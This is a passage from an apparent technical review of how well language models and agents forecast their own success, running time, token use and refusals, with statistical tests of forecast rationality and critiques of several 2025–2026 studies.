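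The paper does not report the intercept or slope of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, their standard errors, or the joint test. It also omits the Brier score and forecast variance needed to recover the slope. AUROC cannot replace these figures, because halving every forecast doubles the slope but leaves AUROC unchanged. The code is public, so anyone willing to pay for the model calls could calculate the missing results.

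### Forecasts with past failures in view

In the next experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. A contract paid $1 for a correct solution to a BigCodeBench task and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told the result. The full exchange stayed in the conversation for later offers.

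The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got slightly different tasks. Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, can come in $2^9 = 512$ orders, and each model went through every order once, so half the contracts in each position were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract.

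The forecasts on the first contract are not a fair test of bias, because the researchers picked the tasks by their outcomes. Someone who knew that 58% of the pool was solvable, but could not tell the tasks apart, would rationally forecast 58% and look eight points too high. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract, when it could see a record of its own successes and failures.

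That alone does not prove inefficiency. Suppose a model starts at 80% and gives this belief the weight of ten earlier tasks. After four successes and four failures, its forecast should be

$$\frac{8 + 4}{10 + 8} = 67\%.$$

A forecast that hardly moves is stronger evidence against rational updating. To drop only from 80% to 79% after the same record, a rational forecaster would need an initial belief as strong as evidence from about 230 tasks. GPT-4.1's average forecast showed almost no change over the nine contracts, even though its prompt stated that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", and this is hard to defend as efficient use of information. The case against Claude Sonnet 3.5 is weaker because it lowered its forecasts somewhat. Also, to the extent that it declined contracts it would have failed, its record overstated its success rate across all the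 contracts offered, since models saw no outcomes for contracts they declined.

The usual test for weak efficiency, which regresses each forecast error on the number of earlier failures, would be misleading here. Every order of contracts appears once, so the next task is equally likely to be solvable or not, whatever came before. A model that ignored its record would therefore pass, while a sensible learner would fail, because it would forecast lower after a run of failures than after a run of successes, making its errors predictable from the record. The better measure in this design is the mean error at each position, which should shrink as the record grows.

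### Whether decisions follow the forecasts

Sonnet 3.5 changed its decisions much more than its forecasts. By the fifth contract it accepted about half the offers, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

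Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions were rational if one takes the stated probabilities at face value. At each level of accumulated profit $w$, they looked for a threshold $p_T$ such that the model accepted contracts above it and declined those below. Such thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers also worked out what value, or utility $u$, each model would have to place on money for its thresholds to be optimal. A model exactly at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

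$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

The resulting utility always rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent, and the models appeared risk-averse. The researchers concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational and that the poor results came from inflated forecasts.

The evidence for this is thinner than it looks. Rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\big[u(w) - u(w-1)\big].$$

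The fraction is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so utility must rise with profit, and no model could have failed that part of the test. The test can therefore only check whether the thresholds are consistent. Each model wrote its probability and its decision on the same line, so it may have made the decision to match the probability it had just written.

The models may appear averse to risk because their decisions allow for the inflation in their own forecasts. Risk aversion alone would produce a threshold of 80% only if each extra dollar were worth a quarter as much to the model as the one before, which is an extreme attitude to stakes this small.

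### Forecasts after every step

The last of the three experiments used the 499 usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Five OpenAI and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or editing a file. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually fixing the issue. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that they would be judged on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether they succeeded.

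All the Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they gained information about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the models' forecasts to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. A rational forecaster would be unbiased after every call, so the mean error at each step is a separate test of rationality, and the Sonnet models failed it by more at later steps.

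Discrimination changed differently. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would not. Only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) ranked tasks significantly better after submitting than after the first call. Models that reasoned before answering were no better than the others at forecasting or at revising their forecasts.

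### Newer models and harder problems

All of these models are now well behind the frontier, but at least one much stronger successor was also overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each a probability, then worked on them for almost three weeks with web search, numerical tools and parallel copies of itself. It settled nine of the 87 problems that remained after the researchers removed those that were ill-posed or already solved.

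| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The mean forecast was 62% and the success rate 10%. Khaitan and colleagues do not run the regression, but a straight line fitted to these bands is roughly $y = -0.38 + 0.79f$. The joint test rejects strongly, with an $F$ of about 130, although the slope alone is compatible with 1, since its robust standard error is about 0.4. This standard error understates the uncertainty, because five of the nine successes came from two groups of linked problems.

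On this evidence, the model's forecasts were consistently about 50 points too high, but they somewhat distinguished easier conjectures from harder ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. Subtracting 51 points from every forecast would cut the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.088, though always forecasting 10% would do almost as well, at 0.093.

The model picked only problems it gave at least a 50% chance of success. Selecting by forecast doesn't bias the test against a rational forecaster, which should still solve 60% of the problems it rates at 60%. The same is not true of selecting by outcome, as in the contract experiment. The lack of forecasts under 50% does make the slope harder to estimate.

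Forecasting errors are smaller on more ordinary work. *Blind Spots* collected forecasts on two sets of command-line tasks from GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and two small models with about nine billion parameters each. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, while the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by somewhat less than their success rates fell.

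GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of those tasks, so forecasting 73% for every task would have scored 0.20 or better. The small models would also have scored better by always forecasting their own success rates. An overseer would therefore have gained nothing from any of these forecasts without recalibrating them.

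### Why time and tokens call for logarithms

Running time and token use, the quantities being forecast, vary enormously. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over models and runs, the task that used the most tokens used about seven million more than the one that used the fewest. On the same task, one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another, although the highest token use in four runs was more typically twice the lowest.

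The largest tasks dominate an ordinary regression on such data. Suppose a model always forecasts twice the time it needs: 10 minutes for a 5-minute task and 100 minutes for a 50-minute one. The longer task contributes 100 times as much squared error, though both forecasts are too high by the same factor. Regressing actual times on forecasts gives a slope of 0.5, which makes it look as if the model exaggerates the differences between tasks.

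In logarithms, the regression is

$$\log y = \alpha + \beta \log f + u.$$

The model whose forecasts are always double the outcome now has a slope of 1 and an intercept of $-\log 2$. The slope shows whether forecasts rise in proportion to outcomes, and when it is 1, the intercept gives the constant factor by which they are off.

On the logarithmic scale, the rational values depend on whether the model forecasts the median or the mean, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. If the possible outcomes, given the information available to the model, follow a normal distribution on that scale with standard deviation $\sigma$, a rational forecast of the median gives $\alpha = 0$ and a rational forecast of the mean gives $\alpha = -\sigma^2/2$. The slope is 1 in both cases, provided $\sigma$ is the same for every task. A test of the intercept therefore needs a prompt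 that explicitly asks for the median.

### Running time

Here the models' forecasts are usually too high. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would take on each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a poem or fixing a bug, and then timed them. GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 4.4 times the actual time and GPT-5's averaged 7 times. The medians in the table are a little lower because a few forecasts were far too high and raised the averages. The last three rows come from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), who gave agents 222 longer tasks.

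| Model | Kind of task | Typical forecast ÷ actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single response | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | Single response | 6.1 |
| OLMo3-7B | Single response | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single response | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Agent | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | Agent | 1.3 |

(The typical value is a median for the single responses and a geometric mean for the agents.)

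Garikaparthi argues that models have learned from their training data how long people take but have no access to their own speed, which depends on hardware, network delays and how many requests the provider handles at once. None of this information appears in the prompt. The newer results support this argument. Sol, Astra and Fable 5.1 all gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runs took 6, 10 and 13 minutes, so the differences in bias come largely from differences in actual speed. Models' forecasts do seem to take into account that they are faster than people. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Sol's time estimates for a skilled human were about three times as long as its estimates for itself. For Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable, they were about four times as long.

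If a model has no information about its own speed, consistently overestimating how long tasks will take is weaker evidence of irrationality. A model that guesses its speed wrong will be wrong in the same direction on every task, so 222 errors may all come from one mistake. Feedback ought to correct such a mistake quickly. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13 times to 2.3 times. The tasks before and after the feedback were different, and there were only five of each, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

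Garikaparthi also reports that GPT-5 did worse than chance at saying which of two tasks would take longer, getting 2 of 11 pairs right. But these pairs were chosen because the harder-looking task had finished sooner, so even a rational forecaster would fail on them if difficulty was its best available clue. On randomly chosen pairs, the models were almost always right. The correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual times was 0.65 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for GPT-4o, while the two small open models showed no significant relationship.

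Correlations do not give the slope. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do report slopes in logarithms, 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, but they regressed forecasts on times. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope runs the other way:

$$\beta = b\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log f)},$$

where $b$ is the slope they report. They do not publish the two variances. A rough reconstruction is possible from the size of the typical miss and the width of the confidence intervals, assuming bell-shaped errors. It puts $\beta$ at about 0.6 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 0.4 for Astra. If that is right, the forecasts vary considerably more than the models' knowledge justifies, although the published slopes look close to ideal. Someone with the raw data could settle this in a few minutes.

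### Token use

Bai and colleagues found that all eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, underestimated how many tokens they would need for coding tasks. Each model could inspect the code and run existing tests before making its forecast, but was told not to write a fix. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for at most about 15% of the variance in actual use.

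For every model, most forecasts were too low, so they fail whether the model was forecasting the mean or the median. Good median forecasts should be too low about half the time, and good mean forecasts less often.

Bai and colleagues removed the prompt's worked example, which ended with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, for the two models that could still follow the instructions without it. The underestimates became worse, so the example probably did not cause them.

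The shortfall was greatest for input tokens, the text a model reads. An agent's software sends it the whole conversation again at every step, so it pays repeatedly for the same material. If the first request is $L$ tokens long and each step adds $g$ tokens, then $n$ steps use

$$nL + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With $L = 5{,}000$ and $g = 2{,}000$, 20 steps use 480,000 tokens and 40 steps use 1.76 million. A model that expects half the steps it will really take underestimates its input almost fourfold, but its output only about twofold.

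This helps explain why models overestimate time but underestimate tokens. They probably base their forecasts of time on human work, and they write much faster than people. Human work is a poor guide to token use because people don't reread the entire record of a job before each new action. A model could even underestimate the number of steps in both forecasts and still overestimate the time, if it overestimates the time per step by a larger factor. It would therefore be wrong to call models generally optimistic or pessimistic about themselves. However, none of these studies compares forecasts of time and tokens on the same runs, so the explanation remains untested.

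### How much budget is left

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts made during a task. They recorded agents solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, fixing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run, stopping at every step to ask the same model to either give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task had become impossible. The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

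In all 20 combinations of model and task, the range was too low more often than too high. In the software tasks, between 6.5% and 44% of the ranges contained the true value. A low hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the ranges were meant to contain the true value. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test because it compares forecasts of token use with a stated 90% standard. The ranges that agents gave before starting work contained the actual figure only 53% of the time. Ranges from a statistical model trained on earlier runs did so 82% of the time, which is still below 90% but much closer.

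Lin and colleagues also found that models recognise failure late. In runs that eventually failed, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it sounds, because the figure covers only failed runs. If a group of runs look alike partway through and 70% of them will succeed, "feasible" is the best answer for all of them, including the 30% that will fail.

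The warnings were useful when models gave them. Stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Training improved the forecasts, though perhaps by less than the accuracy scores suggest. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the box-pushing puzzles, and its accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But the far larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7% of these puzzles, so the small model could have gained most of that accuracy by learning to label nearly every puzzle impossible. The share of its ranges for the remaining cost that contained the true value rose less, from 10.5% to 47% after further training. Other models trained in the same way kept only 17% to 36% of their trained score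 when tested on a different kind of task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains the agent to forecast while it acts, so the training may also change the agent's behaviour.

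## How a forecast should change as the work proceeds

When an agent forecasts the same outcome at every step, we can test each forecast against that outcome. We can also test how the forecasts change, because a rational forecaster does not expect its later forecasts to be higher or lower, on average, than its current one.

Let $f_t$ be the forecast after step $t$ and $I_t$ the information available then, so that a rational forecast is $f_t = E[y \mid I_t]$. If the forecaster forgets nothing, $I_{t+1}$ contains everything in $I_t$, and

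$$E[f_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[E[y \mid I_{t+1}] \mid I_t\big] = E[y \mid I_t] = f_t.$$

By the law of iterated expectations, a forecaster's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after learning more. Its expected revision is therefore zero, which is called the martingale property. Suppose an agent puts its chance of success at 60% and is about to run some tests. It can reasonably plan to say 90% if they pass and 30% if they fail, provided it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. But if it expects to say 70% on average after the tests, it should say 70% now.

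The property constrains the average revision, but doesn't require rises to be as common as falls. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) illustrates this with a politician who will lose an election if they make one gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises the chance of winning, and a gaffe sends it to zero. Similarly, an agent that could make a fatal mistake at any step should grow a little more confident after almost every step.

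All the forecasts must also be about the same event. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the target at each step is the chance that the whole episode will succeed, so the property applies. It would not apply if the model judged at each step whether its latest action was correct, because each judgement would be about a different action.

A forecaster that always says 50% never revises its forecast, so it passes any test based only on revisions. Adding the outcome to the end of the sequence solves this problem, because the last revision is then the ordinary forecast error. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove that a sequence of forecasts is calibrated, with each forecast taking account of the earlier ones, exactly when the sequence with the outcome added is a martingale.

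### Slow and excessive reactions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether past revisions predict later ones. In regression form, this is

$$f_{t+1} - f_t = a + b\,(f_t - f_{t-1}) + u,$$

and a rational forecaster has $a = b = 0$. A positive $b$ means that a forecaster who has just revised upwards will probably do so again, as happens when news enters the forecasts too slowly. Nordhaus found positive correlations in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Economists often have only a few forecasts of each event, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, pooled them across events to make the test more powerful. This suits agents well, since a researcher can easily collect a few forecasts on each of several hundred tasks.

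Coibion and Gorodnichenko brought in the outcomes. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), they regressed forecast errors on the latest revision:

$$y - f_t = \alpha + \delta\,(f_t - f_{t-1}) + u.$$

Suppose an agent starts with a forecast of 50% and should move to 80% if a test passes or 20% if it fails. If it moves only to 60% or 40%, outcomes average 20 points above its forecast after a 10-point rise and 20 points below it after a 10-point fall, so the slope is $\delta = 2$. If it moves to 95% or 5%, a 45-point revision is followed by an average error of 15 points in the opposite direction, so $\delta = -1/3$. A positive slope indicates underreaction, and a negative slope indicates overreaction.

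Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive slope in forecasts averaged over many people, but this does not show that any of those people were irrational. If each person sees a different part of the news, the average reacts slowly even when every individual reacts correctly. Averaging over copies of a model that have seen different evidence would create the same problem.

In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) ran the regression separately for each of 24 professional forecasters of American inflation and found that the coefficients changed over time. The policy shifts that Hajdini and Kurmann describe can change the coefficients even for rational forecasters, making them seem to underreact in some periods and overreact in others.

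### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's own test compares how much a forecaster's beliefs move with how much certainty the forecaster gains. They measure movement by the sum of squared revisions and uncertainty by $f(1-f)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For one step, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

$$(f_{t+1}-f_t)^2 - \big[f_t(1-f_t) - f_{t+1}(1-f_{t+1})\big] = (2f_t - 1)(f_t - f_{t+1}).$$

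The first factor on the right is known at step $t$, and the second averages to zero by the martingale property. So the expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

Take an agent whose forecasts run 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and finally 1, when it succeeds.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
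| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The forecasts moved 40% more than the gain in certainty warranted, but a rational forecaster could easily do this on one path. Suppose someone watches two fair coins land and forecasts whether both will be heads. The forecast starts at 0.25. If the first coin is tails, it drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a movement of 5/16. These movements average 3/16, which is the initial uncertainty, though neither equals it. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational path starting at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, so 0.35 is unremarkable. An average of 0.35 over several hundred such tasks, however, would be evidence that the forecasts move too much. As a rule of thumb, they advise against using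 the usual standard errors unless the movement across all paths adds up to at least 3, which takes about a dozen paths if each starts at 0.5.

In a test of more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. Excess movement can come from overreacting to news or giving too little weight to earlier evidence, while underreaction and confirmation bias tend to produce too little movement.

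The table also shows that the test can miss irrational revisions, because any revision that starts from exactly 0.5 contributes zero. An agent that always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would violate the martingale property on every task, and the test would not detect it. Formatting errors can also inflate the measured movement. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* records a confidence of 0.5 whenever the agent leaves out its forecast, so one omission between two forecasts of 0.9 would add 0.32.

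### Growing doubt on successes and failures alike

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts before, during and after programming work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task. A separate instance of each model, which could read files but not run code, made the forecasts.

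Before the work, the forecasting instance received the task and the repository. During the work, it received the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run's steps. After the work, it received the finished patch. In a variant of the last condition, the prompt also included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Mean estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
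|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| At 25% of the steps | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| At 50% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| At 75% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| After the work | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Actual success rate | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

If revisions average zero, the mean forecast over all tasks should stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. Claude's fell by 41 points between the first quarter and the third. Chance cannot explain this, because individual revisions lie between −1 and 1, so with 100 tasks the standard error of a fall that size is at most 9 points, and probably much less. GPT's and Gemini's mean forecasts fell by 20 points, which is just over two standard errors even if the revisions were as widely spread as possible.

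Claude's forecasts therefore changed in a predictable direction, which rational forecasts would not do. Anyone who knew the pattern could have improved the early forecasts by lowering them. The forecasts also fell too far, from 31 points above the success rate to 10 points below it. The mean revision is enough to detect this downward drift. Augenblick and Rabin's statistic would be a poor way to detect it, since they note that other tests are better at catching drift towards one particular outcome.

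The derivation of the martingale property assumes checkpoints that can be identified at the time, but nobody knows where 25% of a run lies until the run has ended. If failing runs tend to be longer, a rational observer would grow doubtful as a run went on, and the observer's average forecast could be lower at 75% of the steps than at 25%. But this doubt would be concentrated in the runs that failed.

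Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed, so if anything its doubt grew more where it was less justified. A rational observer's confidence would have risen on the successes by enough to balance the falls on the failures. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, which is almost chance. GPT's loss of confidence had no detectable relationship with the outcome either. Gemini's AUROC improved from 0.49 to 0.64, but the size of its falls in confidence was not significantly related to success.

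This may be because unfinished work looks like failing work. After 75% of the steps, the observer sees an agent that has spent a long time on a problem and still has no complete patch. When Claude saw the finished patch without the record of the run, its mean estimate rose back to 0.61. The prompt may also have added to the doubt, since it included an instruction to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion.

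These results do not show what the working agent would have predicted, because a separate instance made the forecasts. The forecasts before the work were made in nearly the same way as in the fresh-context protocol, but for the later ones a model judged a record or a patch produced by another copy of itself. Barkan and colleagues questioned Claude Sonnet agents while the agents were working, and those agents grew more confident instead. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so comparing them does not show whether the difference comes from who makes the forecast.

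### More evidence and a harder look

The models' estimates ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though the models had the patch to look at by then. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. In one case, a model gave a fix to a web browser's dark mode a 45% chance beforehand because it might not find the right setting name. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent-looking solution distracts from how hard the task was.

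There is too little data to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals were about as wide. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so its figures are based on very few successes. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models show the same pattern, but the models attempted the same 100 tasks, so the results are not independent.

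The prompt to look for bugs lowered the mean estimate by 12 to 15 points, which is itself a sign of irrationality. The bug-hunting instances did look harder, taking 23 steps on average instead of 13 and costing more than twice as much. But by the law of iterated expectations, looking harder should change how much a forecaster trusts each patch without changing its average forecast.

The bug-finding prompt mainly lowered GPT's average estimate, by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones. Platt scaling, the two-number correction on the log-odds scale, corrected the average far better. It gave GPT's ordinary reviews an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. This low error is less impressive than it sounds because GPT's reviews barely distinguished good patches from bad. The correction would therefore move almost all of the estimates close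 to 35%, and forecasting 35% for every patch would give an error of zero.

The bug-finding prompt may have added real information for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant (the p-values are 0.18 and 0.09). Claude's Brier score with this prompt was 0.26, the best of any model, but always forecasting Claude's success rate would have scored better, at 0.20.

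### The Martingale Score

Regressing revisions on the current forecast gives another test of the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to study how language models' beliefs change as they reason. The regression is

$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{earlier}} + u,$$

where $b$ is the probability given to an answer before and after a step of reasoning. The score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further, or at least fall less, than low ones. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

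They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasts of world events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper. The same regression would work on self-forecasts, though none of these tasks involved them. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no system prompt, one that encouraged critical thinking, or one that told them to defend their existing belief.

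With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 on world events, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on contested opinions. Each score is the slope for a single step, so if a slope of 0.1 applied at each of five steps, two beliefs that began 20 points apart would end about 32 points apart on average. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average. On world events, the combinations of model, prompt and method with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, but He and colleagues could not show this for paper decisions.

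An obvious objection is that noise in the first belief distorts the slope. Suppose the recorded belief is the true one plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. When the error is positive, the recorded belief is too high and the next revision will tend to be downwards. For a rational reasoner whose errors are independent from step to step, the expected slope is

$$\beta_1 = -\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}.$$

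If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and errors have a standard deviation of 5, the slope is about −0.06. Because this noise lowers the scores, it cannot explain the positive ones, which would probably have been higher without it. It also makes scores near or below zero hard to interpret. In debates about world events, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was significant, which could mean that debate prevents entrenchment or that noise hides it.

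In Augenblick and Rabin's test, by contrast, noise looks like excess movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that, for agents running experiments, noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to the movement at every step but cancels out of the fall in uncertainty.

A more serious problem is how He and colleagues measured beliefs. They had a judge model, usually GPT-4o, estimate the probabilities instead of asking the reasoning model for its own. The judge read all the steps at once and gave a probability for each. It was told to use only the current and earlier steps, but it could also see the later ones. If its early probabilities lean even slightly towards where the reasoning is heading, they will predict the next revision, and a perfectly rational reasoner will get a positive score.

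This leakage could be large enough to matter. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, revisions have a standard deviation of 10, and each recorded belief includes a fifth of the revision about to follow, a rational reasoner will show a slope of about 0.04. That is roughly the average that He and colleagues found on world events. With those spreads, leakage cannot produce a slope much above 0.06, so the higher averages on opinions and paper decisions are better evidence of entrenchment.

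He and colleagues checked the judge against other models and two people, and the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. But the human evaluators did the task the same way as the judge, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared tendency to look ahead. Hiding the later steps from the judge would remove the problem, but would require a separate call for every step.

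## Yes-or-no forecasts of refusal

Researchers who ask a model whether it will refuse a request usually want a yes or no, not a probability. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression gives misleading results on yes-or-no answers. If a model refuses a certain kind of request with probability 0.7 and estimates that probability correctly, its best answer is yes, which will be wrong 30% of the time.

Now add an equal number of requests that the model refuses with probability 0.2, for which its best answer is no. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the regression line passes through the refusal rate after each answer:

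$$\alpha = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{no}) = 0.2, \qquad \beta = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{yes}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{no}) = 0.5.$$

With 50 requests of each kind, the slope is almost six standard errors below 1, so the test rejects rationality even though nobody with the same information could have given better answers. When forecasts are yes or no, the regression tests for perfect foresight, because an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 would require the model to refuse every time after a yes and never after a no.

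A yes-or-no forecast gives the more likely outcome, which statisticians call the mode. A forecast of a quantity can also be a mode. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) tested Americans' forecasts of their own income. It rejected rationality when it treated the forecasts as means or medians, but could not reject it when it treated them as modes.

### Manski's condition

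Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out what yes-or-no answers should look like if the people giving them are rational. The article, which appeared in a journal in 1990, concerns surveys that ask people whether they expect to have a child or hold a job. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible says yes when the probability is above one half and no when it is below. Averaging over everyone who gave the same answer yields

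$$P(y=1 \mid \text{yes}) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \;\ge\; P(y=1 \mid \text{no}).$$

The event must happen at least half the time after a yes and at most half the time after a no. This allows large gaps between forecasts and outcomes. For example, if everyone has a 51% chance of doing something, everyone should say yes, and only 51% will do it.

People do not always meet even this condition. In an American survey from 1970, only 41% of the women who intended to have their next child within two years did so. The condition did hold for women's intentions to have more children at all: 66% of those who intended to had a child within five years, compared with 12% of those who did not intend to.

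The condition also applies within any group of requests that the forecaster could recognise, because if every probability is above one half, the average in any subgroup is too. A researcher can therefore check it separately for each topic or type of request, much as a test of efficiency checks whether forecast errors are related to available information.

Two assumptions limit the test. The first is that a missed refusal and a false prediction of refusal are equally bad. Manski later replaced the threshold of one half with one that depends on how bad each error is. If a missed refusal is three times as bad, a model should answer yes whenever the probability of refusal exceeds 25%. The second assumption is that no single event changes many outcomes at once. If a provider updated a model between the forecasts and the responses, hundreds of forecasts could be wrong for that one reason.

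### Gondil's experiment

Gondil ran the main study of refusal forecasts, applying the fresh-context protocol to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study used 300 requests, each in three wordings, giving 900 forecasts per model. The requests covered ten topics: weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Gondil assigned them to five levels of harm: 50 clearly safe, 50 edgy but benign, 100 borderline, 50 likely harmful and 50 clearly harmful.

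The models were right between 80.0% and 95.7% of the time. Accuracy depends on how well a forecaster can tell the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and on how readily it predicts refusal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these discriminability and response bias. Signal detection theory separates them by assuming that each request gives the forecaster some evidence that it will refuse. The evidence follows one bell curve for requests it will refuse and another, centred lower, for requests it will answer. The forecaster predicts refusal when the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

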